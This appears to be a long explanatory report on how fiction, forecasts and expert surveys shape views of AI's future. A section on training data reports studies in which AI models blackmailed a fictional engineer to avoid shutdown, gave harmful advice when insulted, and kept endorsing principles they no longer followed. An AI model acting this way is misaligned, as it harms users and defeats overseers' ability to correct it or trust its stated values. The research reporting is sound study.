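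Boucher and McAvan suspect that the novels are part of the problem. They argue that technology leaders can use the Culture to excuse present harm, because it promises leisure and plenty later. The model for this excuse is Special Circumstances, a secret body of superior minds that does wrong for the sake of a greater good and answers to no voters. On their reading, the books make it seem normal for superintelligent systems to govern on everyone's behalf, which takes questions of power out of politics. They claim only that Banks's stories are convenient for justifying the leaders' behaviour, not that he caused it.

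If they are right, reading Banks more carefully wouldn't help as much as Carroll seems to hope, because a faithful reader could reach the same conclusions. Musk's remark about the stop button fits their account, since he accepts a risk to everyone now for the sake of abundance later. Amodei also praises the Culture, but he is a poor fit because he wants higher taxes on the rich, close scrutiny of AI companies and legal limits on what governments may do with AI. A critic could reply that he is still building the technology and says nobody can stop it. At most, then, the novels make the excuse available, and the evidence that they lead people to use it is weak.

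In *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong* (August 2026), the historian Niall Ferguson says he thinks that anyone who wants to understand AI must read Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, and that Musk's ideas about AI came straight from them. He also recommends William Gibson's *Neuromancer* and Ted Chiang's "The Lifecycle of Software Objects", because readers need the whole range, from malignant corporate supercomputers to AIs that people raise from infancy. Calling Banks a prophet is a little unfair, since he said that the Culture was a symbol and not a blueprint. But Musk has predicted a date for it, and a novel used as a forecast should be questioned like any other forecast. Ferguson also raises a possibility that the novels leave out, that the AI investment boom ends in a financial crisis.

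In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan look for a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They agree that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to be slowed by the pace at which people and organisations change. They want governments to reform institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. If they are right, much of the important work is the kind that novels about finished societies leave out, such as deciding what a hospital should do when its software fails.

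Amodei agrees that many firms will take years to adopt AI, and says this is why he allowed up to five years for the loss of entry-level jobs. He thinks slow adoption will only delay the losses, because start-ups that use AI heavily will replace the companies that don't. He therefore disagrees with Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan mostly about speed. If he is right, a fifteen-year reform that would be sensible on their view would come far too late.

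### The case for describing good futures

Defenders of positive visions reply that having none is worse. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* complains that people who warn about AI mention its benefits only in phrases like "curing disease", so nobody can say why the risks are worth bearing. It praises Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* as one of the most concrete attempts to do better. Amodei argues that fear is not enough to make people cooperate, and that they also need to fight for something that would leave everyone better off. In a footnote, he admits that referring to Banks breaks his own rule against science fiction, but he defends the genre as one of the only sources of "expansive thought experiments about the future".

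This only partly answers the critics. Bellofiore and Vertova object to a vision that leaves out who owns the machines, though they admire the Culture and have no objection to imagining abundance. Some of this criticism also applies to Amodei's essay, which spends pages on how AI would cure diseases but only a few paragraphs on how people would live once they couldn't earn wages. He says this is because he has no clear answers, which is honest, but it leaves the hardest part of the good future unexplained.

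Detailed predictions are useful because other people can check them. For example, Amodei says that growth of 20% a year would raise output per person in sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 a year to China's current level, roughly $13,000, in five to ten years.

after 5 years: $2,000 × 1.2⁵ ≈ $5,000

after 10 years: $2,000 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ $12,400

At 20% growth, ten years would be just about enough, but five would not. If the 20% refers to total output, population growth of about 2.5% a year would limit the region's output per person to around $9,700 after ten years. The dream scenario is therefore somewhat less favorable than he says, which readers can work out only because he gave specific figures rather than a general promise that AI will help the poor.

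Amodei also accepts that not everyone will share the political choices in his vision. He suggests that experts in biology, economics and international relations write a better version together, using his essay as a starting point. Amodei, Musk and Hassabis all head AI companies, so they have an interest in which future the public finds attractive.

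## How a vivid story changes judgements of its likelihood

Adding detail to a forecast makes it easier to check and can easily make it more convincing, but it also makes the forecast less likely to come true, because each added detail could turn out to be wrong. Suppose one forecaster says that robots will do most work by 2050, and another says that robots will do most work by 2050 and everyone will live on a basic income. The second forecast can't be more probable than the first, because whenever the second is right, the first is right too.

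### The conjunction fallacy

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) named the "conjunction fallacy", the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In their best-known experiment, 142 undergraduates read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. 85% of them said she was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first cannot be more likely than the second. They argue that people judge probability by how well a description fits, and feminism fits Linda much better than banking does.

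Expertise did little to prevent this mistake. Doctors considered a patient with a blood clot in the lungs, which often causes shortness of breath but very rarely causes partial paralysis. Most of them ranked the two symptoms together as more likely than paralysis. On average, 91% of doctors made the mistake across five such problems.

Giving a motive, as novelists often do, can also make an event seem more likely. In another experiment, students read about a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under investigation again. When one of the possibilities was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. The figure rose to 50% when the possibility was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. This motive rules out killings for revenge or in self-defence, so adding it should have lowered the figure.

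The experiments most similar to debates about AI concerned forecasts. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance of an outcome in 1983, and another estimated the chance of the same outcome together with a possible cause. A few months earlier, 245 Canadian students had answered similar questions.

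| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | The USA and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and they suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |

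The figures are geometric means, which a few very high answers distort less than they would an ordinary average. Adding the invasion more than tripled the forecasters' estimate, although it could only have reduced the true probability.

Some psychologists blame the wording of such questions, because readers might take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* that this can't explain the forecasting result, because each group saw only one version and had nothing to contrast it with. A more charitable explanation is that the forecasters learned something from the question. Someone who hadn't thought of an invasion of Poland might reasonably raise their estimate when reminded of it. In that case, the other group made the mistake of estimating too low, because they hadn't thought of a likely cause.

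The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many such errors disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman had already found that asking about frequencies reduces the errors. When they asked what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men were in each group, and 11% when they also had to estimate how many were over 55.

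Asking for frequencies doesn't always remove the error, however. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues tested 1,032 people in a 2021 replication of a later study on this dispute. The error persisted for Linda but did not appear for a second character, James. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, part of a database of replications, classes the result as mixed. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* found significantly fewer errors when people had a mild financial incentive to be right, and far fewer when they could discuss the question in groups of two or three. None of these studies repeated the forecasting experiment, but they suggest that a reader who finds a scenario persuasive should discuss it with others and ask in how many of 100 possible futures it would happen.

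### Easy and hard things to imagine

Picturing an event can make it seem more likely. Before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. In "The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event" (1978), Carroll reported that the people who had imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the others did, though neither group had learned anything new about the candidates.

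Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely, if the event is hard to picture. For "Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease", Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some read that it caused headaches and aching muscles, which are easy to picture. Others read about vaguer symptoms, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the easily pictured symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease, while those who struggled to imagine the vaguer ones thought they were less likely to.

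A robot uprising is easy to imagine, like the headache, because most people have seen one on screen. A slow loss of human influence over companies and governments is harder to picture, like the inflamed liver. One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked for more concrete detail, which would probably make its scenarios more convincing but also less likely to happen exactly as written.

People imagining the future have also misjudged which problems would be easiest to solve. In the interview by Liu and colleagues, Ada Palmer gives the example of Petrarch, the fourteenth-century Italian poet, who thought war would be easier to defeat than plague. People have since made more progress against plague.

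### One path or many

The Culture is a very detailed future. It depends on six assumptions: engineers automate all necessary work without using conscious machines, energy is almost unlimited, somebody builds superintelligent AIs, those AIs are kind, they stay kind, and people break away from their old rulers. Suppose that each assumption has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others.

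0.8⁶ ≈ 26%

Each assumption is fairly likely to be true, but at least one is probably false. Banks also gave the Culture drug glands, slap-drones and lifespans of 350 to 400 years, and each of these details makes that exact society a little less likely.

The six assumptions would affect one another. For example, kind superintelligent AIs might find new sources of energy and help people to leave their rulers peacefully. Suppose one assumption had an 80% chance of being true and, if it were true, each of the other five had an independent 95% chance. The chance of all six being true would then be about 62%, compared with about 26% if all six were independent and had an 80% chance each.

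0.8 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 62%

Someone who hopes for a good automated future doesn't need the Culture in particular. A country might tax automated firms and pay everyone an income, or give every citizen shares, or build up a public fund like Norway's. Machines might become so cheap that every town could own enough of them, or a few rich owners might turn out to be generous. Suppose there are five such routes, each with only a 15% chance of success, and again none affects the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

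1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56%

The 26% calculation applies to "the Culture", because every part has to come true, while the 56% calculation applies to "some good automated future", because one success is enough. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge probabilities by constructing scenarios tend to think an outcome more likely if it follows from a chain of likely steps than if it could happen in many unlikely ways, even when the two are equally probable. A reader of Banks might therefore overestimate the chance of the Culture and underestimate the chance of some other good future.

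The routes may share a weakness, though. All five would fail if nobody could keep advanced AI under control or make it kind. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody can, and that each route then has a 30% chance of success. Each route still has a 15% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is lower than if the routes were independent.

0.5 × (1 − 0.7⁵) ≈ 42%

The total could never exceed 50%, however many routes people added. More ways of sharing wealth would then help less than better alignment work.

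The same reasoning applies to dystopias. Orwell's Oceania, with its three great powers and its telescreens, is extremely unlikely to arise in every detail, but people could end up living badly through a small group of owners, unrestrained competition or comfortable dependence. Anyone who adds up the probabilities of the routes to a good future should do the same for the bad ones. If a future can't be both good and bad, the two totals can't add up to more than 100%.

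### Stories as evidence

In "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence" (2007), Yudkowsky objected on more basic grounds to using stories in forecasts. He complained that people began discussions of AI with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as though the films recorded something that had already happened. A real event is evidence because it could have turned out otherwise, whereas a screenwriter decides how a film turns out and usually chooses what will hold an audience.

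Yudkowsky also argued that storytelling is unsuited to forecasting even when the author is careful. An unsure forecaster can give one outcome a 60% probability and another 40%, but a novelist has to pick one and write it as if it were certain. Once people have seen an idea in a film, they spend their time arguing for or against it, although nobody had any evidence for it. He thought the worst damage was that relying on other people's imaginations stops people from using their own.

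His argument applies equally to hopeful stories. The benevolent Minds in Banks's novels are no more evidence of how AI will behave than the murderous Terminator is.

A story can still reveal a possibility that someone has overlooked. Tversky and Kahneman warned about scenarios but accepted that they can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. A political thriller would have helped the forecasters who hadn't thought of Poland. Similarly, an economist who expects robots to make everyone rich might read *R.U.R.* and notice that workers could lose their wages years before bread becomes free. The play doesn't show how likely that is, so the economist would need evidence, such as how quickly prices have fallen after past inventions and how long displaced workers have gone without pay.

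A story shows that something is feasible only if its mechanism would work in the real world. Orwell's surveillance would work, but Banks's invented Energy Grid wouldn't.

### Which stories the public believes

The British public found most of the familiar stories about AI more worrying than exciting, according to a representative survey in Cave, Coughlan and Dihal's "Scary Robots" (2019). The survey covered eight common ideas of what AI might do, four hopeful and four fearful. Only the ideas that AI would make daily life easier and that it would help people live longer caused more excitement than concern. The other two hopeful ideas, that AI could provide perfect companionship and that it could give a country military strength, worried more people than they excited.

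The survey's respondents were most familiar with ideas about automation, followed by the idea of AI becoming more powerful than humans. A quarter thought AI meant robots, perhaps partly because of films. Many felt they had no influence over how AI developed. The survey took place before ChatGPT, when few people had knowingly talked to an AI that could hold a conversation.

In a later American survey, published in April 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 64% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts. Only 17% of the public expected AI to be good for the country over that period, compared with 56% of the experts.

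Neither survey shows that fiction caused these worries. Someone who has seen a supermarket replace its cashiers with machines has reason to expect job losses even if they have never read Vonnegut. The experts may know more about the technology, but many also earn their living from it.

### Stories that AI systems learn from

Stories about AI may also influence AI itself. Language models learn by predicting text, and *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) notes that the training data of open models such as Meta's LLaMA contain a great deal of fiction. A model might learn to misbehave from text about AIs that misbehave, a possibility that the researcher Alex Turner named "self-fulfilling misalignment" in 2025 and that Amodei has also raised.

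Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested it by training small language models from scratch that differed only in their training text about AI. Two of the models received extra documents, about 1% of their training text, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. Each model then answered thousands of questions, each with one acceptable and one harmful option. One question was whether an AI designing its successor should make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own.

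| What the model read about AI | Harmful choices, situations covered by the extra documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a far larger effect than bad ones. The extra documents about bad AIs raised harmful choices by six percentage points in the situations they covered and not at all elsewhere. Removing discussion of AI reduced harmful choices by more than that, which suggests that ordinary text does some harm, but the filter took out news and technical articles as well as science fiction. After all the models had the same further training in being helpful and safe, they were told to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model trained on good examples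 still made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about bad AIs also did better than the ordinary one.

These results are limited evidence about the effect of novels, because most of the extra documents were dense descriptions of how an AI behaved and closely resembled the test. When Tice and colleagues tried fiction alone, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a kind and steadfast AI companion, it worked much less well. They suggest that too much of the text in stories is plot and scenery. *Special Persona Training*, a progress report on a related attempt, describes "mildly positive" results from half a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of stories about benevolent, angelic creatures. Tice and colleagues' models were also far smaller than leading ones and only had to choose between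 two answers. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes preliminary experiments that apply the method on a larger scale, and notes that earlier work had not tested it on the most advanced models or in realistic tasks where an AI acts on its own.

Stories worked better at Anthropic. In 2025 the company reported that AI models, including its own Claude, sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have and stories about admirable AIs. Compared with using the other documents alone, adding one set of about 12,000 stories reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult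 conversations. They also narrated the AI's reasons and feelings, which Kutasov and colleagues think may have helped, though they aren't sure why the stories worked.

*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* objects that many people took research by Kutasov and colleagues to show that writing about bad AI makes AI bad. ("Hyperstition" means a fiction that makes itself true.) The objection is fair, because a remedy can work without showing what caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude picked up its expectations of AI from science fiction, but they didn't test this by adding or removing such stories. Their most efficient remedy was a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people facing ethical dilemmas, rather than fiction about AI. It cut misconduct in three tests from 22% to about 1%.

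Stories without AI can affect a model too. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character responded to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. After the same training without those 100 stories, it gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

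The models copied some characters more than others. In a similar experiment with another model, Kimi-K2.6, helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another. The model showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. If ordinary training works the same way, a kindly doctor who turns cruel when insulted could be a worse influence on a chatbot than a killer robot that doesn't resemble the chatbot. But the experiments used short, repetitive stories in a final round of training, whereas a novel is a tiny part of the text a model is trained on.

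Later training can also undo what a model has learned from documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on documents about dispatchers who chose trading ships according to a charter of principles, even when a cheaper ship was available. They then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which following the charter and seeking profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. In conversation, both versions of the model still endorsed the charter about equally often, so asking about their principles would not have revealed which one had mostly stopped following it.

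## What forecasters say about which future will come

Before forecasters can assign probabilities to the future of AI, someone has to divide it into outcomes they can tell apart. In *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak divided it into five. They modeled the paper on a 1995 essay in which Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on the answers to open questions about how hard certain problems are to compute. Those answers are mathematical facts, so the world we live in, of Impagliazzo's five, is fixed even though we don't know which it is. The future of AI also depends on what people do, and humanity could move between Aaronson and Barak's worlds.

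### The five worlds

In the AI-Fizzle scenario, progress in AI stalls fairly soon. AI takes over some jobs and raises productivity, but like nuclear power it never delivers most of what people expected. One possible reason is that each gain in reliability may take far more computing than the last, in which case people could remain cheaper than AI for most jobs.

In Futurama, AI changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It does much of the work of human experts at a small fraction of the cost, but people still use it as a tool, and on the whole it reduces poverty and gives more people health care and education. AI-Dystopia has much the same technology, but governments and companies use it to watch everyone, a tiny elite gets rich while others lose their jobs, and rulers no longer depend on people who might refuse an order.

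In Singularia, AIs improve themselves without needing human data or hardware. They treat people as benevolent gods might and provide unlimited abundance. In Paperclipalypse, equally powerful AIs wipe out humanity, either because they are hostile or because people are in the way of another goal, such as making paperclips.

If AI doesn't fizzle, two questions sort the other four worlds.

| | Good for people | Bad for people |
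|---|---|---|
| Civilisation recognisably continues | Futurama | AI-Dystopia |
| Civilisation does not recognisably continue | Singularia | Paperclipalypse |

The Culture belongs in Singularia, and an automated version of Orwell's Oceania belongs in AI-Dystopia. The slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is harder to place. A society run by AIs, where people survive but live badly, fits neither AI-Dystopia, where people still command the machines, nor Paperclipalypse, where nobody is left alive. Aaronson and Barak say that their list isn't exhaustive and that we might end up in a mixture. They also accept that some people could call a future Futurama while others called it AI-Dystopia, which would make a bet on it hard to settle.

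Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in the comments that Paperclipalypse doesn't require an AI with one strange, overriding goal. He argued that an AI with thousands of desires would be just as dangerous if satisfying them used up everything nearby and none of them involved people living well. Barak replied that the single goal was meant only as the usual depiction. A reader who takes the paperclips literally will be judging a much narrower event and should give it a lower probability.

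Each world calls for different laws. Regulation hardly matters in AI-Fizzle. In Futurama, its purpose is to keep the world from becoming AI-Dystopia, so Aaronson and Barak suggest antitrust and open-science rules that prevent a few companies or governments from controlling AI. They also suggest that developers test some systems before wide release, as drug companies test medicines. In Singularia, rules would be unnecessary, except perhaps to speed AI up. In Paperclipalypse, ordinary rules might delay the catastrophe by a few years, and only something like a worldwide ban backed by military force could prevent it.

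Some of these policies conflict. Open science would spread power in Futurama, but in Paperclipalypse it would help more people build the machine that kills everyone. Someone choosing between policies therefore needs at least a rough idea of which world is more likely. Aaronson and Barak gave no probabilities because they wanted only to make the assumptions explicit. They suggested that people might focus on the other worlds however likely Paperclipalypse is, because little could be done about it. That is reasonable only if nothing between ordinary rules and a military ban would help.

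### Forecasts on the five worlds

Other people soon supplied the probabilities. Metaculus is a website where people make forecasts and earn points for accuracy. Manifold is a market that uses play money, called mana. Its traders buy shares in an outcome, and the price of a share serves as the outcome's probability. The table gives the most recent complete set of figures for Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* and Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?*

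| | Metaculus, July 2025 | Manifold, *Which Scott Aaronson AI world*, December 2025 | Manifold, *Which AI future*, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% | 6% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% | 30% |
| People taking part | 230 | 77 | 69 |
| Closes | 30 December 2049 | 2150 | 2150 |
| Who decides | Metaculus | Manifold's moderators | The user who created it |

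By November 2025, 245 people had made forecasts on Metaculus, and the figures had changed little. Futurama had risen to 30.6%, AI-Dystopia was at 24.4% and Singularia was at 19%. The other two scenarios together made up the remaining 26%.

The combined probability of the two good outcomes, Futurama and Singularia, is 47% on Metaculus and 74% and 55% in the two Manifold markets. The Manifold markets have identical probabilities for Futurama and for AI-Dystopia, and similar ones, 45% and 49%, for AI transforming civilisation beyond recognition. Their traders disagree about whether that transformation would turn out well.

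Singularia's share in *Which Scott Aaronson AI world*: 38 ÷ (38 + 7) ≈ 84%

Singularia's share in *Which AI future*: 19 ÷ (19 + 30) ≈ 39%

The prices are too unstable to be strong evidence that people agree about how powerful AI will become but disagree about whether its effects will be good. In *Which AI future will we get?*, Paperclipalypse stood at 22% when 44 people had traded, 9% when 55 had, and 30% when 69 had. AI-Fizzle fell from 20% to 0.7% while the number of traders in the market rose from 51 to 55 and they traded only 351 mana, less than the 1,000 a new Manifold user starts with. By June 2026 the market had 117 traders, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, so its prices may have changed a lot again.

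Traders also have little reason to correct a wrong price. Someone who knew for certain in 2025 that Singularia was coming could buy a share for 38, but it would not pay 100 until 2150.

(100 ÷ 38)^(1/125) − 1 ≈ 0.8% a year

A bet on Paperclipalypse is worse, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings. When one user asked what the point of betting was, another answered that the price might go up. If people trade for that reason, the price reflects what they expect other traders to think.

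The rules for settling bets on the prediction market *Which AI future will we get?* are loose. Its creator calls it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market" and plans to use the market's own prices as a guide to the answer. Users have asked whether a world war that ended AI research would count as AI-Fizzle, and whether AI that mainly made the rich richer would count as AI-Dystopia.

On a stricter Metaculus question about extinction, forecasters in October 2025 gave a 2% chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. They also gave 2% to will_aldred's (2024) *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* Yet Paperclipalypse, which means extinction, had 16.5% with a deadline 50 years earlier. Different people answered the questions, which may explain part of the gap, and the format is another likely reason. A forecaster who has to divide 100% among five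 named worlds may hesitate to give any of them as little as 2%, and may use Paperclipalypse for every future in which AI takes over and things go badly.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach many more specialists than these websites. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts to assign probabilities to five outcomes of very advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The experts gave the two bad outcomes a combined probability of about one in three.

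In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers a similar question in a survey that 2,778 of them answered. Of those who replied, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

AI Impacts also asked how likely it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who got this wording gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A mean so far above the median implies that a minority gave very high figures. For example, if eight researchers in ten said 5% and the other two said 60%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16%.

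The question's wording includes permanent disempowerment, so it covers some dystopias as well as extinction. A researcher who thought people would survive comfortably but never regain control of their future could answer 90% without expecting anyone to die.

Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, provided that science continued undisrupted. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could fully take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that were better at every task should be able to do every job. The 69-year difference suggests that many researchers had no settled view of when an automated economy would be possible, and that the wording of the questions led them to think of different obstacles.

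By January 2026 AI Impacts had not published results from a newer survey, but others had reused its questions on different groups. The organisers of an event at Harvard University adapted the extinction question for their audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, three times the AI researchers' mean. People who attend a talk on AI risk are probably more worried than most, and the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" in brackets and offered ranges to choose from. AI had also progressed for more than two years between the surveys, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the higher mean.

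Participants in a survey on forecasting AI progress in 2025 were also gloomy. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of them gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, and half expected machines to reach high-level intelligence by 2030. Their median forecasts for the year's tests of AI research skills were mostly accurate, which is some evidence that they can judge how fast AI improves but little evidence that they can judge how it will affect people.

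*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had encountered few of the central ideas in AI safety, which is one reason not to assume that their average estimate of the risk is carefully considered.

### Superforecasters against AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful answers by having people debate their forecasts. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI or other dangers. Others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about politics and economics over the next year or two. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for persuasive ones. Hadshar and the institute give the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. Here, a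 catastrophe means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| By the year | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, AI experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

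The AI experts' figure for extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters'. For 2030 it is 200 times as high.

Part of the disagreement was about when very capable AI would arrive. In a later survey, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI existed by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from nine times, so most of the gap remained. Among other things, the teams had argued over whether an AI could reach people in remote places, whether it would have any reason to, and whether governments would give it control of critical systems.

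Nobody will know for decades which group was right, so the institute scored participants on the long-range questions by how well they predicted one another's forecasts. People who did this well tended to expect less danger. The top fifth of the AI experts, a group of only five people, put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%. Superforecasters did better than experts mainly at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have talked to for years, so their higher scores don't show that they understand AI better.

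The choice of experts, however, may have raised the estimates of risk from AI. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. All the forecasts also predate the release of ChatGPT.

In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, and asked them to look for the source of their disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. The institute had chosen people who disagreed, so the size of the gap shows little about opinion in general. An existential catastrophe was defined as either extinction or a period of at least a million years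 in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below a million. A permanent dictatorship over eight billion people would not count, and neither would a world in which AIs ruled and people lived on in comfort.

The format in which people answer can affect their forecasts even more than the definition does. In another of the institute's surveys, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. When the question asked for odds of one in some number, the median was roughly one in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. Hardly anyone has practice in judging such events, and people who answered 5% may have just meant "unlikely".

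### The expert panel in 2026

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has surveyed largely the same people every month or so since June 2025. It includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The questions cover benefits as well as disasters, which makes the panel more useful than the tournament for comparing good and bad futures.

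In April and May 2026, 57.5% of the panel's experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 69.8% of the superforecasters and 42.0% of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). But about 68% of the experts thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

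On average, the panel's experts also gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, a 24% chance that it would matter as much as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would matter as much as the rise of humans. That leaves a 30% chance that it would matter less than electricity. AI-Fizzle gets only 6% to 12% in the table above, but those forecasts allowed for AI that might arrive after 2040, and AI could matter less than electricity without fizzling.

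For several later questions, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts to assume either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while with rapid progress it can match or beat the best people at mental and physical tasks, which is close to what an automated economy would need. The table gives the experts' median answers from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

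| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

About 2.5 million people died of those three diseases in 2023, and American life expectancy is now 79. The experts expect faster progress to make people healthier but also to make the future more dangerous.

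The experts' economic forecasts are much lower than those of AI company leaders. Even with rapid progress, the median expert expected rich countries to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% now, and gave only a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. In Korinek and Suh's model, growth reaches 18% once machines can do everything. The experts may think that firms and governments will be slow to use such machines, or that a few tasks will hold back the rest, as Jones and Tonetti argue. Poor countries gain less in these forecasts. The median expert expected them to grow by about 6% a year in 2050, roughly their rate in the 2000s. Some panel members feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries.

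Panel members expected hardly any gain in happiness. People worldwide currently rate their lives at an average of 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10. Most of the panel's median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 to 5.6, whether AI progressed slowly or quickly. Some members pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the figure much. Others expected the wealth to go to a few people, or feared a "crisis in human purpose". If they are right, even a future with long lives and plenty of goods might not feel like a utopia.

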